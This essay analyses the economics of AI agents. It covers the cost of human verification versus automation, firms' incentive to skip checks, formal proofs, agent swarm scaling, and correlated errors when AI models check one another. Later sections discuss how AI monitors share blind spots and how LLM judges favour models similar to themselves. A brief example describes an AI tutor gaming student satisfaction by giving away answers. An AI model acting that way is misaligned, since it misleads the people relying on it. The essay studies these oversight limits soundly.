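An insurer can double its AI claims agents within an hour, but it needs longer to find more people who can tell whether a claim was settled well. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of the whole economy on this difference. They argue that once machines do most work cheaply, useful output depends on how much of that work people have time to check. A manager who can judge one agent's report well may not have time to judge a hundred.

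The theory contradicts Restrepo's conclusion that the economy would lose little without human workers. In his model, compute can do everything that growth depends on. Catalini and colleagues reply that somebody still has to decide what the machines should do, check the results and take responsibility for them. They expect pay to fall towards the cost of compute wherever a machine can measure the result, however much education the work requires.

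### Two costs and the gap between them

In the paper, the cost to automate a task is what a firm pays to have AI do it. This cost rises with the number of things that determine the right answer, and falls as compute gets more plentiful and as knowledge accumulates in public or in the firm's own records. A firm automates the task when this cost is lower than the wage.

The cost to verify is what a firm pays for a person to find out whether the result is right:

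cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*.

Here *w* is the expert's pay, *S* is their experience, and *t* is the feedback latency, the time before the outcome shows whether the work was good. It takes milliseconds to find out that a program won't run, but a bad investment in a start-up may take years to fail. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee the outcome. The firm pays for the check only if it costs less than the verification budget, the most the firm will spend on checking that task.

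More experienced checkers can cost more per check, even if they work faster. If an expert with twice another's experience takes half the time per check but earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more.

The formula's weakest part is that it counts waiting as work. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. But a lawyer can review a contract in an hour even if a dispute would take five years to surface, and the firm can cover the remaining risk with insurance or reserves. The formula probably overstates the cost of checking work whose outcome takes a long time to become known, when a careful reader can find most of the mistakes.

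Agent measurability is the share of tasks that are cheap enough to automate, and human measurability is the share that people can afford to check. The measurability gap is agent measurability minus human measurability. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks. Machines are cheaper than people at 60 of them, people can afford to check 50, and 35 are in both groups. The measurability gap is 10 points, the difference between 60 and 50. But 25 tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. The gap is smaller than 25 because it subtracts the 15 tasks that people can afford to check but machines can't do more cheaply. The paper acknowledges this problem, and the 25 tasks are the better measure of risk. More compute could make machines cheaper at all 100 tasks, but people could still afford to check only 50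 unless checking also got cheaper or firms became willing to pay more for it.

### Four zones of work

The two tests divide work into four zones. An insurer has tasks in all of them.

| Zone | Automating the task | Checking the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Cheap | Affordable | Settling a small food-spoilage claim |
| Runaway risk | Cheap | Too expensive | Estimating what an injury claim will finally cost |
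| Human artisan | Expensive | Affordable | Drying out and repairing a flooded kitchen |
| Pure tacit | Expensive | Too expensive | Regaining a town's trust after a disputed flood settlement |

The injury claim is in the runaway risk zone because an agent can read the file and produce a plausible figure in seconds, while the true cost may not become known for five years. A second expert who spent an afternoon on the same file would only produce another estimate.

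Tasks can change zones. If robots learn to repair kitchens, that work moves into the safe industrial zone. If the best injury adjusters retire and nobody replaces them, claims that the insurer can afford to check today may become too expensive to check. A regulator that fines insurers for bad estimates has the opposite effect, because it makes them willing to spend more on checking. Catalini and colleagues expect the first two changes to happen by default and the third only if governments act. Their paper is theoretical and does not measure how much work is in each zone.

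### Why firms would skip the check

When firms can't afford to check their agents' work, Catalini and colleagues expect most to skip the checks rather than use fewer agents. They reason that a firm keeps all the savings from automation but bears only part of the loss when something goes wrong.

Suppose an insurer's AI agents write repair instructions for 10,000 storm-damaged homes. In 2% of cases the instructions miss something, such as wet insulation, and the home suffers another $600 of damage. A person could catch every such mistake by spending eight minutes on each home, at a cost of $5. The expected damage is $12 a home, so checking is worth the money. But only one owner in four traces the damage back to the repair and makes the insurer pay for it.

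| | Check every home | Check none |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $50,000 | $0 |
| Damage the insurer pays for | $0 | $30,000 |
| Damage the owners pay for | $0 | $90,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $120,000 |

The insurer saves $20,000 by skipping the checks, and the owners lose $90,000. In general, a check is worth making when the expected damage exceeds its cost, but the firm makes it only when its own share of that damage exceeds the cost. Here the insurer would start checking if it had to bear more than about 42% of the damage. Strict liability or compulsory insurance could make it bear that much.

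Competition discourages firms from checking AI's work. An insurer that skips the checks spends $2 less per home than a rival that does them. For this reason, Catalini, quoted by MIT Sloan, doubts that rules limiting AI to assisting people would hold. Firms also have little reason to pay for checks that help their competitors, such as tests that expose a flaw in a model they all use. The same conflict can arise inside a firm. Catalini and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick's account of employees who use AI in secret, since their managers see how much they produce but seldom how carefully they check it.

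The paper also mentions signs that firms do respond to how hard AI output is to check. It attributes the early success of chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code to users being able to judge the output in seconds, which implies that adoption was slower where checking was harder. In February 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs launched an AI agent insured against its failures, after simulated attacks had given the insurers a basis for pricing the risk. Catalini and colleagues expect more firms to sell guaranteed results in this way.

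Their model undervalues unchecked work. It assumes that such work adds nothing to useful output even when it is correct, and that the part that departs from what people wanted also uses up resources. Anthropic's search for security flaws suggests otherwise. Its Claude Mythos Preview model examined 281 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Anthropic attributed this to a shortage of people to do the checking. Of those reviewed, 1,726 (91%) were real. If the rest are similar, the unreviewed list contains about 19,000 real flaws and is already valuable. Only 97 fixes had reached the projects, so checking was not the only bottleneck.

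Checking also doesn't always have to grow in step with output. Sampling works well when copies repeat the same mistake, although the paper describes it as a kind of rationing that firms will be forced into. Suppose the agents misread one type of wall and get 200 of the 10,000 homes wrong. A random sample of 500 homes would contain about ten of these mistakes and would almost certainly include at least one. The sample would cost $2,500, and once the insurer knew the pattern, it could search for the other cases. If the 200 mistakes had nothing in common, the same sample would catch about ten and leave about 190. Sampling would also fail if the reviewer misread that type of wall too.

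### Fewer people able to check

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. The first reason, which they call the missing junior loop, is that people learn to recognise bad work by doing routine work themselves, and firms automate routine work first. Allianz, for example, gave its agents the kind of small claims on which beginner adjusters learn the job.

In the simplest version of the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, and a fixed fraction of it is lost each year. It eventually settles at

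*S* = (*W* + *P*) / *d*,

where *W* is routine work, *P* is practice and *d* is the fraction lost. Suppose a tenth is lost each year, nobody does any deliberate practice, and AI suddenly takes over half the routine work. Experience will eventually fall by half, which doubles the cost of each check if pay stays the same. But the decline is slow. After five years experience is down by 20% and checking costs 25% more, and after ten years the figures are 32% and 46%. The firm saves on junior wages immediately, while the shortage of experts builds up over a decade and affects its competitors as well.

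The evidence so far concerns only the first step, the fall in junior employment. Brynjolfsson and others, cited by Catalini and colleagues, found that these losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaced work instead of assisting with it. This fits the theory, but it is too early to see whether these occupations will lack experts in the 2030s. A study of robotic surgery comes closer to showing the effect on skill. Trainee surgeons got less practice once robots arrived and had to learn essential skills outside the usual training.

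In the paper's equation, time spent checking adds nothing to experience. Yet the paper advises firms to train juniors by rotating them through supervised checking and showing them unusual cases and past failures. A junior who reviews forty claims a day might learn more than one who settles five, or might learn only to approve whatever looks normal. The paper also suggests simulated practice, which AI could make cheap. According to the paper, this remedy is limited because AI can also learn any task that a simulator can reproduce perfectly.

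They call the second reason the codifier's curse. When an adjuster overrules an agent's reading of a flood exclusion and explains why, the firm can use the explanation to improve the system. The adjuster is paid well for this, but it makes their own judgement less scarce. Refusing would not help much, because another adjuster with similar knowledge could supply the same explanation. Experts might do better as a group if they all withheld their explanations, but each one gains by selling theirs before the others do.

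This argument seems to explain experts' pay better than it explains a shortage of checking. If the system learns to read the exclusion correctly, the insurer needs fewer people to check its readings. Records of rejected drafts and near misses also help the remaining experts check faster, and the paper recommends collecting them for that purpose. Recorded knowledge therefore worsens the shortage only if it increases what agents can do by more than it reduces the need for checks.

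### Work that a machine can check

Some results need no human checker. In formal verification, someone states in mathematical language what a program must do, and a proof shows that it always does so. A small program called a proof checker tests every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again.

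Checking mathematical proofs by computer can save a lot of human time. Reviewers spent months checking Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a version in the proof language Lean in 11 days. That version is 13 million lines long, far more than any reviewer could read, but a computer can check every line.

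Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the method to ordinary software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, code that many other programs reuse. Such proofs used to take experts years, too long for most projects. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

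The work began from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Unlike a fuzz test, which covers only the inputs it tries, a proof covers every input within stated limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 points where the tests enter the libraries, limited to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one kind of chip running Linux. Within those limits, the programs finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing their built-in checks.

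A program can pass all of that and still do the wrong thing. Payout software, for example, can subtract the excess twice without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns mistakes of this kind, in which software breaks a rule that its developers took for granted. Such mistakes rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. A proof could rule out the double subtraction, but only if somebody first wrote down that the excess should be subtracted once. Wayne (2026) explains in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that TLA+, a popular language for describing software designs, likewise can't be used to verify a property until someone has stated it.

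People therefore still have to check the statement of what the program should do, and the assumptions about the machine it runs on. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* that this has become the bottleneck now that proofs take little work to produce. The assumptions can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes testing a compression program with a proof of correctness and finding a memory error in the Lean software underneath it. But jmason.ie's 2026 post of the same title reports that 105 million runs turned up no memory errors in the program itself, and that both bugs found were outside what the proofs covered.

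These remaining checks cost much less than checking every piece of output. A person reviews the statement once and the machine applies it to every case, so checking becomes part of the fixed cost of automation. Catalini and colleagues accept that proofs are easy to verify, and they go further by counting any check a machine can perform, such as an automatic software test, as ordinary work instead of verification. Under that definition, verification always needs people, whatever machines learn to check, so it is more useful to ask how much verification remains.

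### How much office work is like this

Even within software, proofs suit some parts better than others. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to the car's seat. Engineers can state exactly what the engine must do, but the right seat depends on who sits in it. Keles thinks software close to its users has no single standard of correctness to prove.

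Most office work seems to be the kind that a program can check only in part, though nobody appears to have measured the share. In a food-spoilage claim, a program can confirm that the policy was in force, that the payment matches the receipts minus the excess, and that the insurer has not already paid, but not that the freezer was full. Using fixed rules, a program can check more of the work in bookkeeping or payroll, but much less of a letter to an angry customer or a summary of a long dispute, where the worst mistake may be leaving something out.

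Firms can check some office work by seeing how customers respond. An insurer can send two versions of a renewal letter to 5,000 customers each and count how many renew. Nobody has to judge the letters, and AI agents could write a new pair every week. This works when the result comes quickly, customers can see what they are getting, and the seller loses money if they don't like it. But the insurer can't tell from renewals whether the more successful letter misled customers about flood cover, which they may discover only after a flood. Catalini and colleagues give a similar example of an AI tutor that pleases students by handing them the answers.

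Markets can also be slow to reveal a mistake, even when the firm itself pays for it. The paper's example is Zillow Offers, a business that used an algorithm to price and buy houses. It overvalued them, learned this from the market only after buying them, and collapsed in 2021.

Much office work can't be checked against a rule or a quick result. Whether it falls in the runaway risk zone depends on whether AI can learn to do it. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Catalini and colleagues cite, expects AI to struggle with tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success, because it has little to learn from. If he is right, much of the work that is hard to check is also hard to automate well. But a firm may hand over a task once the output looks good enough, and estimates, summaries and strategy papers can look good even when they are wrong.

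When results take years to arrive, a firm can sometimes check an agent's work against old cases instead. An insurer with thousands of closed injury claims can have an agent estimate their cost from the early documents, then compare the estimates with the final costs. This takes days. A new insurer has no closed claims to use, and even an established insurer would learn little from its old claims after a change in how courts award damages.

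## What parallel copies cost and how well they divide work

An insurer that runs twice as many agents on food-spoilage claims gets through twice as many claims for twice the compute, because no claim depends on another. A hundred agents writing new claims software, however, have to divide up the parts, wait for each other's results and avoid duplicating work. More copies therefore get proportionally more work done when a firm has many separate cases, but on one large job the gain depends on how well the job divides.

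### Five agents for every researcher

OpenAI has measured what happens when a firm's own staff can run as many agents as they like. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents to write software, run experiments and find out why experiments fail. A second instalment followed on 18 November. Both value the agents' work at the list prices an outside customer would pay to use the models from its own software. OpenAI's cost is presumably lower.

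| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily agent use, median researcher | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent running time, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per day |

Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By October, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

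Spending has recently doubled about once a month, according to Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (words or parts of words) in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold. Among users of OpenAI's Codex agent in general, only a little over 10% manage three or more agents at once at some point in a week.

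Dividing the median bill for these agents by their average running time gives about $24 per agent-hour in August and $53 in October. The October figure is higher than the median American claims adjuster's hourly pay of $37.51. Both estimates are rough and probably too low, because heavy users pull average spending well above the median. Running time per person rose by about 80% while the bill quadrupled, so each hour became more expensive. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's possible explanations include more activity, a move to more expensive models and changes in how the models and their software behave.

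Even a company that owns its chips can't use them for other work while they run another agent or experiment. In August, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its strongest model, Astra, and the number of chips assigned to one kind of training on Astra fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. OpenAI concludes that compute stays valuable under new restrictions and moves to other uses.

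More agents also need more attention. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. At the October rate, a researcher who hands out four of the shorter tasks can expect about two to need help or fail, and one who hands out eight can expect about four. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months before the September report needed at least one intervention. The improvement since March may partly reflect better choices about what to delegate. Success rates also vary by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

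In a survey, 101 people at OpenAI said how much of their team they would give up for three months with the best agents. The median answer was 40%, The Rundown AI reports. By that answer, six researchers with agents are worth about ten without. At October's rates, the agents of six researchers run for about 34 workdays each day and replace four colleagues, so it takes between eight and nine agent-workdays, or about $3,600, to make up for one colleague's day. This estimate rests only on opinions about a hypothetical trade, from people who have already arranged their work around agents, but it is far from one agent replacing one person.

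Output is harder to measure than use. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown. OpenAI expects progress to rise more slowly than such counts because researchers spend more of their time on tasks that agents cannot do. The evaluation group METR found that scores on clearly defined tasks at Anthropic were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. That is a large effect on a whole company's progress, but far smaller than the growth in agent use.

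Most of OpenAI's agents probably work on separate tasks that a researcher hands out. When several agents share one task, they also have to coordinate.

### The price of finishing sooner

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord of swarms, groups of agents that work on the same job in parallel. Ord found that a swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four ran at the same time, they could finish in about half the time.

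Let *N* now stand for the number of agents. Ord's finding fits a rule in which *N* agents together do as much as one agent working *N*^λ times as fast. If λ is 1, the work divides perfectly, and if λ is 0, extra agents add nothing. The time to finish a given job then falls in proportion to *N*^(−λ). The firm pays for *N* agents over that time, so the total cost rises in proportion to

*N* × *N*^(−λ) = *N*^(1−λ).

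If λ is 0.5, sixteen agents finish in a quarter of the time one agent would take, at four times the cost. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes" among human researchers, who duplicate each other's work or compete for the same discoveries. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.48 and 0.70.

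In this range, a swarm always costs more to run than a single agent that could do the same job, so it makes sense only when waiting is expensive. Suppose an agent costs $50 an hour and would need sixteen hours to find and repair a fault in an insurer's payment system. The table assumes λ is 0.5 and shows the total cost of compute and delay.

| Agents | Hours to finish | Compute | Total if delay costs $200 an hour | Total if delay costs $800 an hour |
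|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $800 | $4,000 | $13,600 |
| 4 | 8 | $1,600 | $3,200 | $8,000 |
| 16 | 4 | $3,200 | $4,000 | $6,400 |
| 64 | 2 | $6,400 | $6,800 | $8,000 |

If *c* is the cost of an agent-hour and *d* the cost of an hour's delay, the best number of agents is

*N*_best = (λ/(1 − λ)) × (*d*/*c*).

With a λ of 0.5, this is *d*/*c*, which gives four agents in the first case and sixteen in the second. A λ of 0.7 would give about nine and thirty-seven. A swarm is worth paying for when attackers are already using a security flaw, or when a whole team is waiting for an experiment. If a report is due at the end of the month, finishing it early has no benefit, so the insurer should use one agent if one can finish in time.

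The formula gives one reason firms might use swarms more as agents get cheaper. If *c* halves and the cost of delay stays the same, the best number of agents doubles, so compute spending on the job falls by less than half (about 29% when λ is 0.5).

Ord's λ is an average over certain tasks and ways of organising a swarm, so a firm can't assume it will get the same result. The programming-tool company Cursor had two generations of its swarm software build the database program SQLite from scratch. The company reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Cursor sells such software, but the result is plausible because better organisation can remove duplicated work.

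### Work that has to wait

However well the work is organised, an agent can't start a step before the result it depends on exists. Suppose a difficult flood claim takes ten hours of work, and four of those hours go to steps that must happen in order: inspecting the house, estimating the repairs, and negotiating with the owner. Even unlimited agents would need at least four hours, so they could finish the claim at most two and a half times as fast as one agent. The λ formula has no such limit, so it must fail for large enough groups.

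Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates this by treating a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are complete. A typical network has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and steps in the deepest layer take ten times as long as those in the first. With Chai's settings, the steps add up to roughly 3,000 units of work and the longest chain of dependent steps takes about 94, so a swarm could finish at most about 33 times as fast as one agent. By Ord's formula, reaching that speed would take about 150 agents if λ is 0.7 and about 1,100 if λ is 0.5.

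Chai also distinguishes between finishing many steps and finding one very good result. He modelled his networks on two real searches for better ways to train AI models. In the one for a language model, the best recipe was 94% of the way down the network. Agents that spread out over the early layers would complete many steps without getting near it. Copies help more in a search where any of a thousand independent attempts might succeed than in one where each success builds on the last.

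Experiments with real agents show a similar split. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group, all with the same token budget. On financial analysis, where agents can examine sales and costs separately, a group with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each step changes what the player can make next, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse. Because the budgets were equal, messages between agents left fewer tokens for the problem itself. Groups also tended not to help on tasks where a single agent already succeeded about 45% of the time or more. Newer models may coordinate better, but they still have to take the steps in order when each depends on the one before.

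Groups of agents can also fail at work that should divide well. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of seven multi-agent systems into fourteen types. Some failures began with vague instructions about the task or who should do what. In others, an agent did not pass on information that another needed or ignored what it received, or the group stopped without properly checking the result. Most of these problems would be familiar in a human office, and clearer roles and shared records should help with many of them.

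When results build on each other, one mistake can also waste the work of many agents. The Rundown AI reports that in a large set of mathematical results OpenAI released from an internal model in October 2026, a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Similarly, if an insurer's agents build one pricing model together, a wrong figure in an early table can spoil everything that uses it, whereas an isolated slip in settling one of many separate claims leaves the rest unaffected.

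### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the clearest success so far in dividing one large job. Dozens of agents and one researcher produced the first proof in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher to direct them. They used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one seventh as long.

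Early attempts at the first proof failed because agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of everything still to be proved. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could see which pieces were ready to work on. Each statement and its proof had a separate file, so agents didn't edit the same text, and the computer could check each file without the others.

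Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well. Once agents agree on the exact wording of a statement, one can prove it while another already uses it in a later proof. The order of the steps therefore matters much less than in the flood claim, where nobody can negotiate until there is an estimate. The proof checker also accepts or rejects each piece separately, so an agent doesn't have to read another agent's work before relying on it. The agents also had Wiles's proof to follow, so they had to work out a great deal of detail but didn't have to find the main idea.

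For the second run, Anthropic replaced Prove2Me with general tools. One lead agent divided the problem among 999 helpers. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The agents needed separate machines because when about 100 of them had shared one, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The cost of a large team therefore includes machines as well as tokens.

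The second run used about twenty times as many agents as the first and worked nine times as fast, but the number of agents was not the only change. The second team used an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, while the first had used an internal model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. Martin also reports that the second team received 47 lemmas, or intermediate results, that the first had already proved, along with a list of 60 statements leading up to the theorem. The second run used a third as many tokens. In Ord's formula, adding agents never reduces the total unless λ is above 1, so the other changes must have caused the drop. Two runs are not enough to separate the effect of the model from that of the head start.

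Many of the second team's 999 helpers may also have spent hours waiting for a task or for the proof checker. The team produced about 70,000 output tokens per agent-hour, compared with about 450,000 for the first team if "dozens" means fifty. The lower rate could also mean that the newer model needed to write less. Running 100 agents with the same model on the same 47 lemmas would show how much the other 900 added.

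### Ten thousand agents, or a million

In September 2026, an even larger group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved an open problem by proving that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth force acts on the fluid. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) reports that the effort took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Together, the agents ran for about 880,000 hours, or 100 years. If a λ of 0.5 held for a group this large, which is a big assumption, one agent could have found the proof in about a year with a hundredth of the tokens.

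Sunehag, of Google DeepMind, argues that a group can outperform each of its members and still need more total work than a single system with the same combined resources. Some of the extra work is setting up the group and keeping it organised. One agent that remembers the state of the project and directs the others can avoid some of this work. The Fermat team, with its single lead, and the insurer, with its planner agent, both follow this pattern.

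In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that running huge numbers of agents in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable. Ord's figures give this view some support. With a λ of 0.5, a million agents achieve what one agent would if it ran a thousand times as fast, and each piece of work costs a thousand times as much as it would with one agent. Extra speed also helps little when a task depends on slow events in the outside world. According to Clark, researchers at DeepMind expect AI scientists to run short of physical resources and experimental tests before they run short of promising ideas.

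But Ord was disappointed that λ wasn't lower, because a lower value would have made it less likely that AI systems could rapidly speed up their own development. A thousandfold gain in speed is still enormous for a developer that can pay for it. Clark thinks the returns could improve further as people learn how to make agents coordinate. The Navier–Stokes proof also counts against a strong version of Naam's doubt, since a large group did solve a famous open problem. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the same model working alone for longer might have solved it too.

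This argument matters less for most employers than for AI developers, which may gain a great deal by finishing a discovery a year early. An insurer may well have ten thousand separate claims, but it seldom has a single problem that ten thousand agents could usefully work on.

### Whether running costs keep rising

Ord has also argued that agents will remain expensive to run. Developers now improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards models for solving problems. Ord thinks this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so a firm must pay for more tokens each time it runs the model to get the improvement.

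He supported this with charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. When the model used 100 times as much computing on each mathematics problem, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much computing to train the model, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training.

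Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the cost lasts. On Epoch's very rough estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, because smaller models are trained to imitate larger ones, chips improve, and newer models need fewer tokens to reach an answer. In April 2025, one of OpenAI's models needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of a hard mathematics test, and by December a newer one needed about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold at an annual rate.

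Epoch also doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the computing axis, and training methods have improved since OpenAI made them. In one later study, a better method gave more than twice the improvement for each increase in training. Epoch acknowledges that its own estimate also has weaknesses. Small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do especially well on standard tests and can be less reliable elsewhere, so the cost of doing a job may have fallen less than the cost of passing a test.

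The two sides are mostly measuring different costs. Ord compared models that were the best available when they came out, on tasks that kept getting longer. Epoch measures what last year's ability costs this year. OpenAI's researchers want the best model for the hardest task it can attempt, and their bills have risen steeply. Hard tasks are still expensive for outside customers too. Clark cites a test of work in partly automated laboratories in which Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.3% of tasks at $40.61 per task. That is about $90 per success, not counting the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

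An insurer that automates food-spoilage claims needs roughly the same ability every year, so it should benefit from the decline that Epoch describes, but the savings may be small. Suppose a claim costs $0.22 in compute, about the same as the equipment requests that Yang and colleagues studied. If that cost fell tenfold, the insurer would save 20 cents per claim. A two-minute human check of each claim would still cost $1.25, so the total would drop only from $1.47 to $1.27.

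## Whether copies can check one another

Nearly all of that $1.27 pays for the person who checks the claim. A second AI instance could do the check for a few cents, and the insurer could start as many checkers as it liked. Human checking would then no longer be the limit Catalini and colleagues take it to be. But a second check helps only if it catches errors the first one missed, and a copy of the first checker may miss the same errors.

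### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *q* of the errors in a batch of claims. If their misses are unrelated, the second misses a share *q* of whatever got past the first, so *q*² of the errors get past both. The correlation ρ measures how far their misses coincide. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when both checkers miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is

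*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, and 13.6% when their misses have a correlation of 0.6. If the checkers are identical, they miss the same 20%, so the second check catches nothing more.

Adding more copies may not help much either. A correlation of 0.6 could arise because every copy misses the same 13% of errors and each misses 8% of the others at random, as the middle column of the table assumes.

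| Number of checkers | Errors that all miss, if independent | If ρ = 0.6, with a shared blind spot | If identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 10 | Almost none | 13.0% | 20% |

A second copy of the same model, with the same instructions and the same file, belongs near the right of the table, though randomness in its answers will let it catch some slips. A different model should fall somewhere in the middle. A person is probably further to the left, though a confusing claim confuses people as well as models. People become less independent when they work from material the AI prepared. If Allianz's audit agent left a suspicious receipt out of its summary, a claims professional who read only the summary would miss it too.

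A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice. If an AI misses 20% of errors and a tired adjuster independently misses 30%, 6% remain after both checks. If the checker is instead a second model that also misses 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first model's, about 14% remain.

A second AI check can save more than it costs even if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose 10,000 claims contain 1,000 errors of $250 each, and the first AI checker stops 800 of them. Having a second AI check the remaining 9,200 claims, at 22 cents each, would cost about $2,000 and stop another 64 errors, worth $16,000. A tired human adjuster would cost about $11,500 and stop 140, worth $35,000. The adjuster would save more in total but less per dollar spent.

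The insurer could easily fail to notice the correlation. Suppose a person sees only the claims that at least one AI checker flags, and each checker also flags 5% of the correct claims by mistake. If the checkers are independent, the person receives about 1,840 claims and 40 errors get past both checkers. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6 but their false alarms are still independent, the person receives about 1,740 claims, which is almost the same workload, but 136 errors get through. To measure ρ, the insurer can give both checkers old claims with known errors. If each checker misses 200 of 1,000 errors, and both miss the same 110, ρ is (0.11 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.44.

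### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the rate was 42% across 349 models, compared with 13% for random choices.

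These rates measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while ρ describes whether they go wrong on the same questions. Both matter if a checker works out each claim afresh and compares results. With *q* at 0.2 and ρ at 0.6, the first agent and the checker are both wrong on 13.6% of claims. If they reach the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, about 8% of all claims pass with an unnoticed error. On the other 5%, their answers differ, which reveals a problem even though neither is right.

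Models from the same company had more errors in common, but accuracy mattered more. On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, having the same developer raised the chance that they gave the same answer by about 2 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy, roughly the step from an average model to one in the top sixth, raised it by more than 5 points. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. A firm that picks the two most accurate models therefore gets fewer errors overall, but the models have more of the remaining errors in common.

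Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how such similarity affects judging. They started from a measure called error consistency,

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. For two checkers with the same miss rate, this is equal to ρ. Their own measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it takes account of how much probability each model gives to each answer.

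Nine models then judged, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers allowed for the judged model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

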